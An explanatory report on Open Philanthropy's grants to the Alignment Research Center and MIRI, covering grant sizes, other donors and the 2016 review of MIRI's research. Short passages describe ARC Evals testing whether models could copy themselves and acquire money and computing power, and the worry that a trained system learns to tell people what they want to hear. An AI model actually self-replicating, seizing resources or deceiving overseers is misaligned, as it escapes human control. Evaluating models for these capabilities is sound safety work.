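# Open Philanthropy's support for the Alignment Research Center's theoretical research

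## The funder, the two research groups and the question

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that has funded work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) since 2015. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In March 2022 it recommended a grant of $265,000 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and that November it recommended a second grant of $1,250,000. ARC works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Its researchers mostly do theory. They propose training methods, look for cases in which those methods would fail, and work on the mathematics that comes up.

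Open Philanthropy funded an older theory group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), before ARC existed. It reviewed MIRI's research at length in 2016 and made a grant despite what it called "strong reservations" about that research. By early 2022 MIRI had cut back its alignment research, and ARC was hiring. This sequence raises the question of whether Open Philanthropy dropped one kind of theory and took up another. The answer depends on how the funder makes decisions and on what each group was doing when its funding started or stopped.

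### Open Philanthropy and what it means to recommend a grant

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. When Open Philanthropy announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, it said it had helped them give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It now also advises other donors, but its dedicated work with them began in earnest only in 2024. Good Ventures was its main source of money at the time of the ARC grants.

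Coefficient Giving uses the word "recommended" because the organisation that employs most of its staff generally does not pay grants itself. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member, the investigator, finds a possible grantee, discusses its plans and budget with it, and writes up the case for a grant. Senior staff discuss the write-up and decide whether to approve the grant. If they do, the organisation sends a formal recommendation to a separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does the legal checks, takes the formal decision and pays.

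In practice, the staff make the decision. Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy reported in an earlier version of the same guide that it had made more than 3,500 formal recommendations since its inception. Over 99.5% of them led to a grant, and most of the exceptions were cancellations that the grantee had requested. Good Ventures has said that it has no full-time staff and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. The reasons for a grant to ARC or MIRI therefore lie, if anywhere, in the thinking of Open Philanthropy's staff, who normally explain it most fully in a write-up for colleagues.

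Renewal matters too, since the question is about funding that continued or stopped. When a grant nears its end and is eligible for renewal, staff investigate again, and this time they look mainly at progress since the previous grant and at the case for another round. Coefficient Giving does not require formal written reports from most grantees; the investigator usually checks in by phone or with a form, commonly every six months. A group can therefore stop receiving money without anyone having made a public decision against it. (Both versions of the guide are later than the ARC grants, and some details may have been different in 2022.)

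### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021. Before that, according to his website, he ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and completed a PhD in statistical learning theory at Berkeley. In *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, Christiano (2021) wrote that he had left OpenAI at the end of January and was for the moment working alone on theory. He thought there was a good chance that the work would greatly improve alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading AI companies would use those improvements. He also expected to start implementing and testing the techniques in the medium term, "maybe starting quite soon".

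The group was still tiny when it received the first grant. *ARC is hiring!*, a notice the Alignment Research Center published in early 2022, listed two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and described the organisation as "focused on theoretical research".

In a day of this theoretical work, one researcher might propose a way of training an AI system so that it stays honest or helpful. The others then try to tell a plausible story in which the method fails, perhaps because the system has learned to say what people want to hear, or because it represents the world internally in a way that nobody anticipated. If the story holds up, they drop or repair the method without having written any code. In answers to questions about the hiring notice, the Alignment Research Center said that it could "virtually always" rule a proposal out without running an experiment. It was looking for a method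 that would not fail in any plausible story, an aim called worst-case alignment.

This approach is attractive because a few people can get through many ideas quickly and can reason about systems far more capable than any they could test. But the Alignment Research Center notes on its home page that a researcher who rejects every method with a conceivable failure may reject some that would have worked, because real networks have helpful structure that the worst case leaves out.

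Experiments on existing models have the opposite strengths. An experimenter takes a model, trains it in a new way or gives it a task, and measures what it does. ARC soon had its own team doing this kind of work. ARC Evals, a project that Beth Barnes ran and Christiano advised, tested whether leading models could keep themselves running on a server, acquire money and computing power, and make copies of themselves. The testers let a model run code and control a browser, and gave it a task such as installing an open-source language model on a remote machine. They carried out the safe steps and simulated the ones that could do harm. If the model tried to email somebody, for instance, the message went to a researcher, who answered it.

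The team reported that, at that early stage, even the most capable public models could not complete fairly basic steps towards copying themselves. This result is concrete and other people can check it, but it applies only to the models tested, so the tests have to be repeated for each new generation. A theoretical result could in principle cover models that nobody has built yet, but it risks not applying to any real model.

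The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, since ARC's theorists do run some experiments. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, most of the projects ARC offers trainees from the MATS research programme are theoretical, while a smaller number involve implementing an algorithm to see how well it performs. Those experiments check mathematics, whereas the evaluations team wanted to know how dangerous a given product was.

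That team, now called METR, described itself as "largely siloed" from the rest of ARC. It announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December 2023 that it had become a standalone nonprofit. It still evaluates new models before their release. METR has called 2023 its first full year of operation, so the project must have started in 2022, the year Open Philanthropy made both grants.

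Both ARC grants were for general support, which a grantee may spend on any of its work. Good Ventures' entry for the larger grant, *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, gives its purpose as "For general support." ARC's donation page, *Alignment Research Center*, ran one appeal for its theory project and another for METR. The theory appeal told donors that ARC expected to spend their money on theory, but the same paragraph said that all donations through the site were unrestricted, so a donor could give because of ARC's theory work without restricting the money to it. Donors who wanted a binding restriction had to be planning to give more than $10,000 and had to write to ARC first.

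Since the split, ARC has focused on theory. *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, a notice from 2023, listed three permanent members of the theory team: Christiano, Xu and Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher with a doctorate in set theory. The notice compared their work to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. By September 2026, ARC listed five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton.

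Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the answer. A heuristic argument is a reasoned but unproven estimate of a mathematical quantity, which a new consideration can overturn. ARC took up heuristic arguments as an approach to ELK, hoping to use them to analyse the behaviour of neural networks.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

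MIRI is two decades older than ARC and has changed direction several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to a MIRI strategy update (2024), the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. That goal was nearly the opposite of MIRI's present one. Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong about this, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it put most of its effort into building a community of people who took the risks of AI seriously. Yudkowsky's essays from those years led to the discussion site LessWrong.

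The institute made technical research its main business in 2013, the year it took its current name. Its programme, agent foundations, was mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should form beliefs and make decisions. One central topic was logical uncertainty, or how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or compute. ARC later wanted something similar from heuristic arguments, so contrasting the two groups as practical and impractical theory would be too simple.

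In its answers from early 2022, ARC said that its goal raised many of the same issues MIRI faced, but that its own style was "algorithm-first" and MIRI's was "understanding-first". ARC starts from AI systems trained by something like today's machine learning and searches directly for a better way to train them. The method must not make the system much weaker than its competitors, must keep working at any scale, and must not depend on guesses about what the network learns. MIRI's researchers wanted first to understand what good reasoning is. ARC thought that most of them considered its goal out of reach without some philosophical breakthrough. ARC's own staff put the odds at perhaps 50-50, and argued that this was enough to justify looking for a worst-case method, since so few people had tried and even a failure ought to be informative.

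MIRI moved away from agent foundations for its own reasons. In 2017 it shifted its main focus to a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions. In December 2020 its leader, Nate Soares, wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan while supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale. Since 2023 it has concentrated on persuading governments and the public to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

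MIRI was also not short of money in those years. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said that it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019 and had not needed one, because of major support in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research ambitions. So whatever one funder decided, it would be misleading to say that MIRI's theorists stopped work because their funding ended.

### The question

Did ARC's theory programme keep its Open Philanthropy funding while MIRI's lost it, and if so, why?

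In the first half of the question, neither "keep" nor "lose" is straightforward. ARC's two grants were not tied to theory, and the second covered two years, so whether the programme kept its support depends on what happened after 2024. MIRI's theory shrank at least partly because MIRI's leaders lost hope in their research. If Open Philanthropy stopped paying for agent foundations, part of the reason may be that there was less of that work left to fund.

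Several reasons are plausible, and more than one may apply. The funder's staff may have thought ARC's research was better, or more relevant to the machine-learning systems that companies were building. They may have trusted Christiano, who had been one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors in its 2016 review of MIRI's papers. Or the two decisions may have little to do with each other, since they were six years apart and both the field and the funder changed a good deal in that time.

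The public record only partly answers this question. Open Philanthropy explained its view of MIRI in 2016 at unusual length. It published only a few sentences about its first ARC grant, describing ARC as developing alignment strategies that industry can adopt today and that will scale to future systems. Those sentences do not mention theory and give no reasons for the grant beyond that description, so Open Philanthropy's judgement of ARC has to be inferred.

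The evidence consists of grant records, the funder's written reviews, disclosures of ties between funder and grantee, ARC's theory, the experiments that tested it, and later grants and public statements. Before looking at this evidence, a reader could easily assume that Open Philanthropy earmarked the ARC grants for theory and that it disclosed its relationships with ARC on the grant pages.

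## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy made two grants to ARC, $265,000 in March 2022 and $1,250,000 in November 2022, and earmarked neither for theory. The second was to cover two years, but Open Philanthropy stated no term for the first. It published a few sentences about each grant, describing ARC's work in much the same wording both times, without mentioning eliciting latent knowledge or heuristic arguments.

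The missing words probably mean little. ARC was openly working on ELK at the time and ran a prize contest on it in early 2022, so the funder's staff almost certainly knew about it. Open Philanthropy was just as vague about its last grant to MIRI, which it described as money for "ongoing research and activities" related to the risks of AI.

Because both grants were for general support, ARC could divide the money between theory and evaluations. The evaluations team was part of ARC until December 2023, a little over halfway through the second grant's term, and ARC paid theorists and evaluators from the same payroll. In 2023 it paid the theorists Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu about $299,000 and $225,000, and Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations, about $225,000, according to Lucidodata's summary of its tax filing, *Alignment Research Center*. Christiano took no salary. These records don't show how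 much of Open Philanthropy's money went to theory.

At these salaries, the first grant would have paid one researcher for about a year. The second, at $625,000 a year, would have paid two researchers and left some money for other costs.

### The MIRI grants beside them

By then Open Philanthropy had made four general-support grants to MIRI. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* dates the first to August 2016. MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the $500,000 was for the coming year and would pay for work on its agent foundations and machine learning agendas. Of the six grants, this one came closest to being labeled as support for theory, but only in MIRI's description. Good Ventures recorded its purpose as general support.

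In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and increased it to $3,750,000 over three years. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, and MIRI expected to spend the money mostly on salaries. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes a two-year supplement to that grant for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships. Open Philanthropy made the supplementary grant in February and added to it in November, bringing the published total to $2,652,500. The largest grant, $7,703,750, followed in 2020. Open Philanthropy published no term for it, but MIRI announced that the money would be split over two years.

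| Grantee | Date | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | $500,000 |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | $1,250,000 |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | $1,326,250 |
| MIRI | 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | $3,851,875 |
| **MIRI, total** | | **$14,606,250** | | |
| ARC | March 2022 | $265,000 | Not stated | Unknown |
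| ARC | November 2022 | $1,250,000 | Two years | $625,000 |
| **ARC, total** | | **$1,515,000** | | |

Open Philanthropy gave about $14.6 million to MIRI, whose research it had publicly doubted, and about $1.5 million to ARC. If it preferred ARC's theory to MIRI's, the totals do not reflect that preference.

MIRI received more in total partly because its grants covered a longer period. They ran for about six years, from August 2016 to 2022, and averaged roughly $2.4 million a year. ARC's grants covered two years and eight months, from March 2022 to November 2024, and averaged about $570,000 a year. MIRI therefore received a little over four times as much per year.

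Adding up the yearly averages in the table would mislead, because MIRI's grants overlapped. The 2017 grant ran until October 2020 and the 2019 grant until February 2021. If MIRI spent each grant evenly from the date of the award, it was spending almost $2.6 million a year from both. For some months after the 2020 grant started, the combined rate from all three would have been $6.4 million a year. MIRI probably never spent Open Philanthropy's money that fast, since a grantee can hold money back for later years. ARC's first grant has no stated term. If it was supposed to last until the second one arrived eight months later, it was worth about $400,000 a year.

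MIRI was also larger than ARC. It had a budget of about $2 million a year when Open Philanthropy first reviewed it, so the 2016 grant covered about a quarter of its costs. ARC's grant was the smallest of the six, but it was large for a group of two researchers because it could pay for one of them.

The totals are an even weaker guide to how Open Philanthropy treated the two bodies of theory. About $14.1 million of MIRI's $14.6 million came in October 2017 or later, and agent foundations stopped being MIRI's main focus that same year. Nobody has published how much of that money still went to agent foundations, or how much of ARC's went to theory. The ten-to-one figure therefore compares total funding for two organisations that each did several kinds of work.

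It is also unclear whose money paid for the 2020 grant. MIRI first announced it as coming from Open Philanthropy in partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. MIRI later added a note that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership, and that other funders had provided the money, leaving the grant the same size. MIRI did not name those funders, though Good Ventures is the obvious candidate.

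The table leaves out grants for particular projects. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. It also funded other groups through MIRI, and recommended $100,000 over two years for one of them, AI Impacts, which studies strategic questions about advanced AI. Including these two grants would barely change the ratio.

### After November 2022

On 17 November 2025, around the time it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy still listed only the two 2022 grants to ARC on its website. It appears to have published no grants to ARC under the new name either.

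The second grant's two-year term ended in November 2024, and the published record shows no renewal. MIRI's support from Open Philanthropy had ended in much the same way about two years earlier. Open Philanthropy had funded MIRI for about six years and ARC for less than three. This record is evidence against the idea that it dropped one theory group and kept the other.

Coefficient Giving's published list of grants would not necessarily show any money that might have reached ARC through another grantee. For example, its $160 million grant to Resolution, a newer alignment research group, includes a small budget for passing money on to others.

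Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, gave MIRI $10 million under his own name in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That is more than any single grant in the table and about two-thirds of the four MIRI grants combined. MIRI thanked Moskovitz and did not mention Coefficient Giving, so the gift does not belong among the funder's grants. It shows that Open Philanthropy's main donor still supported MIRI, but it is poor evidence of a new interest in agent foundations because MIRI had already turned from research to advocacy.

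Moskovitz also took part in the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for wealthy donors to make. In that round, the fund recommended that he give $435,000 to the Eisenstat Research Program and $239,000 to AI Impacts, with MIRI as the receiving charity for both. It recommended no grants to ARC from any donor.

### ARC's other donors

ARC's largest publicly recorded donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the second half of 2022 he was due to give ARC $2,179,000 for general support, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2022). This grant is larger than Open Philanthropy's two grants combined.

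To set its grants, the fund had six recommenders each estimate, for every applicant, how much value further money would add as the grant grew. They discussed and revised their estimates, while Tallinn decided how much weight to give each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The process is designed to favour an applicant that one recommender is excited about over one that everybody finds acceptable. One of the six was Scott Garrabrant, a theorist from the agent-foundations tradition and an author of some of the MIRI papers that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. He therefore had a say in the round that produced ARC's largest recorded grant for general support, but the fund did not publish who favoured ARC, so his role doesn't show what he thought of its work.

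The fund warned that some of its announced grants might fall through for practical reasons. The ARC grant probably went ahead, since the fund still lists it and the donation-tracking site OpenBook dates it to December 2022.

In the first half of 2023 the fund recommended a larger grant from Tallinn, $3,247,000, for ARC's evaluations team alone. In 2024, after that team had left ARC, the fund recommended $197,000 for general support. It recommended nothing for ARC in 2025 or 2026. The three grants total about $5.6 million, less than half of which was available for theory. Open Philanthropy could have separated the two projects in its grants, as Tallinn did in 2023, but it did not.

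The only one of these grants that names ELK is a small one from the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's report on its grants since January 2022, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), describes support for a gathering where the winners of ARC's ELK contest were to present their work to each other and meet professional alignment researchers. The report gives the amount as $72,000 in one place and $54,543 in another, without explaining the difference.

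Asya Bergal, who evaluated this grant, worked for Open Philanthropy but wrote that the views in her evaluation were her own. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so in a loose sense it paid for perhaps $25,000 to $32,000 of the one grant that explicitly supported ELK. But the fund made its own decision, for reasons that had little to do with ARC's research programme. Bergal expected the contest winners to be unusually able to contribute to alignment, and thought retreats had a good record of getting such people more involved in the field.

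### The FTX grant

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was ARC's one other large donor in 2022. It gave ARC $1.25 million before FTX went bankrupt that November. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required, and that it would set the money aside until it could return it responsibly. In 2024, ARC reported that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

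ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision because it had not spent most of the money and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap".

Open Philanthropy's second grant was for exactly the amount ARC lost, $1.25 million, and dates from the same month as the bankruptcy. Neither organisation published anything linking the two grants, so the records don't establish whether Open Philanthropy meant to replace the lost money. ARC did not name its other supporters, and Open Philanthropy's page mentions only that the November grant followed its own earlier one. The matching amounts could be a coincidence, since grantmakers like round figures and the 2017 grant to MIRI also came to $1.25 million a year. Tallinn's $2,179,000 also arrived at about this time and would have covered the loss by itself.

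### ARC's income and spending

As a charity, ARC has to file yearly accounts with the US tax authority, and several websites republish figures from them. According to one of these sites, Lucidodata, ARC took in about $10 million in 2023 and ended the year with $7.4 million in assets. But Lucidodata also lists ARC's expenses for that year as zero, which cannot be right for an organisation that paid several six-figure salaries, so figures from these sites need some care.

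ARC's assets fell by half in 2024, to $3.7 million, according to the website Grantable. Granted AI's profile, *Alignment Research Center*, also lists assets of $3.7 million, along with revenue of $5.2 million. Together, these figures imply that nearly $9 million left ARC that year.

About half of that went to METR, the former evaluations team. Kindora's profile, *Alignment Research Center*, lists a payment of $4,553,935 to METR for "program spin-off". Kindora assigns the payment to 2025 and Grantable to the 2024 filing, but the earlier year fits better with the date of METR's departure. The payment was three times the size of Open Philanthropy's two grants combined. Tallinn's restricted grant for the evaluations team may account for much of it. It is unknown whether the payment also included money from Open Philanthropy, and there may be no definite answer because unrestricted funds were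 held in a shared account.

That left more than $4 million of outgoings in 2024, which may include the $1.25 million repayment to the FTX estate. The rest would have gone on salaries and the other costs of what was by then mainly a theory group. Even if the whole repayment came out of that year's money, ARC still spent around $3 million, several times the $625,000 a year that Open Philanthropy's grant provided. ARC's theorists evidently had other funding before the grant's term ended, and they have carried on since.

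It is hard to tell who those sources were. Even if Tallinn's 2022 and 2023 grants and all of Open Philanthropy's second grant reached ARC in 2023, they would total about $6.7 million, leaving more than $3 million of that year's revenue without a publicly recorded donor. The gap is wider in 2024, when ARC's revenue was $5.2 million and the only recorded grant was Tallinn's $197,000. Small online gifts do not fill it. On ARC's donation page, *Alignment Research Center*, the appeal for METR raised $20,544 from 20 people, and the appeal for theory had three supporters.

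### Unpublished grants, refusals and reasons

Some of that unexplained income could have come from Open Philanthropy, because funders in this field do not publish every grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, says that 52 of its grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked to be left out of its public report for 2022 and early 2023. Open Philanthropy had published its first two grants to ARC, so the absence of a third from its list is decent evidence, though not proof, that there was none.

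Sites that compile grants from several funders have further gaps. OpenBook's page on ARC, which an AI safety wiki summarises under the title *Alignment Research Center*, records $2.52 million from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, but omits Open Philanthropy's second grant. Including that grant raises Open Philanthropy's share of the recorded money from about a tenth to about 40%.

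Refusals are even harder to find in the records. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37% of the applications it received in those sixteen months and did not name the applicants it turned down. Open Philanthropy's grant lists do not show whether ARC in 2024 or MIRI in 2022 asked for a renewal and was refused, or never asked. Quite possibly neither asked, since MIRI had money in reserve and ARC had other donors.

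The lists don't give reasons either. For the 2016 grant to MIRI, though, Open Philanthropy also published a larger option it had rejected. That option was $1.5 million a year for two years, three times the rate it chose and enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers.

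## What Open Philanthropy wrote about MIRI's theory

Open Philanthropy rejected the larger option mainly because it had doubts about MIRI's research. It explained those doubts at length on the 2016 grant page, because it and others had found MIRI hard to assess and it thought donors would want a frank opinion. MIRI worked outside academia on problems that often belonged to no established field, so few people had the right background to judge its results.

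### How the 2016 review worked

Nick Beckstead, then the program officer for scientific research, led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, did much of the research evaluation. MIRI gave them five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy: three finished papers, one draft, and an unpublished result called logical induction, which MIRI presented in person.

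Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, to see what another new hire might contribute. This also kept out older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. For example, ordinary probability theory assigns only 0 or 1 to the claim that some digit of π, too distant for anyone to compute, is a 7, because arithmetic determines the digit. A sensible reasoner with limited time would say about one in ten, and would make the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to one. MIRI wanted a general theory of such judgements because it expected advanced AI systems to face many questions that they could settle in principle but not in the time available. The remaining result was about whether a reasoning system can trust another system much like itself.

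Open Philanthropy consulted four outside researchers as technical advisors on the quality and relevance of technical work: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers in detail. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed the papers as external reviewers, although the external reviews that Open Philanthropy described add up to only seven. Logical induction, which MIRI had asked to keep confidential at the time, had no external reviewers, but Dewey and Christiano heard it presented and wrote reviews.

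Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer, and talked to MIRI's staff many times. At the end, he, Beckstead, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reprints an email in which Beckstead explained the different jobs of the outside academics and the advisors. The academics were to judge the arguments and the novelty and difficulty of the results. The advisors were to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the risks of AI.

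MIRI pointed out that all four advisors had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper proposing safety research on machine-learning systems. They were unusually well qualified to judge the relevance of agent foundations, because they took AI risk seriously and knew the technology, but they had already chosen a different approach.

### What the reviewers thought of the papers

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the three finished papers, five by outsiders and four by advisors.

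*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, made the best impression. It concerns a program that may replace itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version will also check proofs, so the original program has to establish that those later proofs are trustworthy too. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided the problem by limiting the number of replacements. A version with *n* rounds of checking left can approve a successor with *n* − 1, and each extra round requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets. They implemented the idea in HOL, a logic for software that checks mathematical proofs.

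The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and the reviewer found it hard to predict how well it would work in practice.

The two advisors who reviewed this paper doubted that the problem would ever arise. They expected AI systems to reason much as people do, using rules of thumb and evidence about their own reliability, and so thought Gödel's obstacle would not matter much. One rated the work about as promising as other safety research. The other called it less promising than usual but thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

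*Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, addressed the problem of the distant digit. No program can compute a consistent set of probabilities for every statement of arithmetic, so the paper defined a series of approximations that improve as a computer runs for longer, and proved that an algorithm can produce them. One outside reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, and suspected that there was no general way to tell how close an early approximation was to the final answer. This reviewer had looked at a few other MIRI papers and thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area. The other outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the algorithm did better than earlier algorithms.

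An advisor made a criticism that had more to do with safety. The paper's guarantee covers what a system will believe eventually, after enough computation, so a system could meet it and still be certain of something false, as long as more computation would correct it. The advisor preferred research on the faults of existing methods, and gave the example of work on Q-learning, a popular way of training AI systems by reward. Researchers had noticed that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and had developed a version that fixes this.

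*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, got the worst reviews. It is about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. The method must choose which of a collection of forecasters to follow. In general, no method can match the best forecaster, because too few answers have arrived to show which one it is. The paper's algorithm succeeds in the long run if one of the forecasters already makes the best possible predictions from the available evidence.

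An advisor thought this assumption removed most of the difficulty. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proofs and guessed that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need another month or two to write up a correct argument. The other reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

The fourth paper, Vadim Kosoy's draft on *Optimal Predictors*, got very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish.

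### The verdict and the $500,000

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it would consider funding. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought the same student would have done substantially more with a supervisor.

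This is a harsh comparison for results that MIRI had put forward as some of its best, from four papers written by seven people. But the comparison may undervalue logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work and which only two of the reviewers had heard presented.

The advisors agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, and nobody writes down the rules by which such a network reasons, so a theory of ideal reasoning may not apply to it. The advisors were less negative about other scenarios. Some thought that solving the problems MIRI worked on could be useful, though difficult, and Open Philanthropy called its own view of the agenda's potential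 "particularly tentative".

Beyond the papers, Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It also worried that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on machine learning experience, because it suspected that safety research works best when closely connected to the most advanced systems.

Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant, partly because the review might be wrong. MIRI had worked on these problems for years while few others did, and if its research was better than it looked, a grant could do a great deal of good, because traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longest, was also the most optimistic of the advisors. Other reasons had little to do with agent foundations. MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail,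 and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. It also brought new people into the field, and Open Philanthropy thought it was useful to have a group that was unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. Some of MIRI's staff had started on a second agenda closer to machine learning, which the reviewers had not assessed in any depth. Open Philanthropy also felt it owed MIRI's senior staff something for the large amount of time they had given the review.

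Open Philanthropy thought these considerations could support a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. With $1.5 million a year, MIRI would have stopped prioritizing fundraising and hired as fast as it could. Open Philanthropy settled on $500,000 largely because of what the amount would signal. It was similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give stronger academic groups, and it showed that Open Philanthropy valued MIRI without endorsing it enough to meet all its needs.

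Open Philanthropy also said there was a strong chance it would renew its support after a year. After two years it would probably review that support in more depth, and to continue, it would probably need a stronger and more easily judged case for agent foundations, impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### MIRI's replies

MIRI had expected a poor reception. Before the reviews, Beckstead asked Soares, then MIRI's executive director, to predict them. For each paper, Soares estimated the chance that an outside reviewer would find it good, "meh" or bad.

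| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The one outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both outside reviewers were unexcited |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both outside reviewers were largely negative |

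He did well on the two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues and badly on the HOL paper, which he had thought most people would not understand. He had said he would be quite surprised if anybody called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. When a reviewer found gaps in the paper's proofs, he agreed that the proofs were "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, negative reviews are weak evidence that it had made no real progress. But the same argument could be used to dismiss outside criticism of almost any research, and a funder still has to judge the research somehow. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, which included talking to MIRI's staff at length.

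Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, objected more specifically to judging the work by its difficulty. In comments that Soares reprinted, he argued that progress at this stage mostly meant stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. He expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have simple cores, which reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He thought a hard proof was often a sign that MIRI was still confused. The outside academics had been asked how long somebody else would take to get the same results, which on Yudkowsky's account is a poor measure of the results' value.

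In his comments on the reviews, Soares conceded that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was especially compelling alone, and he agreed with nearly all of the review that contained the "day or two" estimate. MIRI was interested in how the two papers fitted together. One gave a way of respecting logical relations between statements, for example that two contradictory claims cannot both be probable. The other gave a way of learning from patterns, for example that no digit of π seems to turn up more often than any other. The simplest methods for each turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A reviewer who saw only one of the papers could easily have missed this connection.

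Soares wanted a theory of good reasoning first, and hoped it would later help people design systems they could understand. He did not claim that MIRI's algorithms were practical. He traced most of his disagreement with the advisors to two beliefs. He thought that aligning an AI system would be much harder than they expected if nobody understood its reasoning in a principled way, and that basic research had a better chance than they thought of changing what kind of advanced AI people built first. A review of five results could not have settled these beliefs, because they are about the future of the whole field.

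### The 2017 renewal

A year later, in October 2017, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $1.25 million a year. The yearly amount was close to that of the grant it had decided against in 2016, and the new grant ran a year longer.

The main reason was one very positive new review of MIRI's write-up of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves or refutes them. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the wider field regarded as outstanding. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work.

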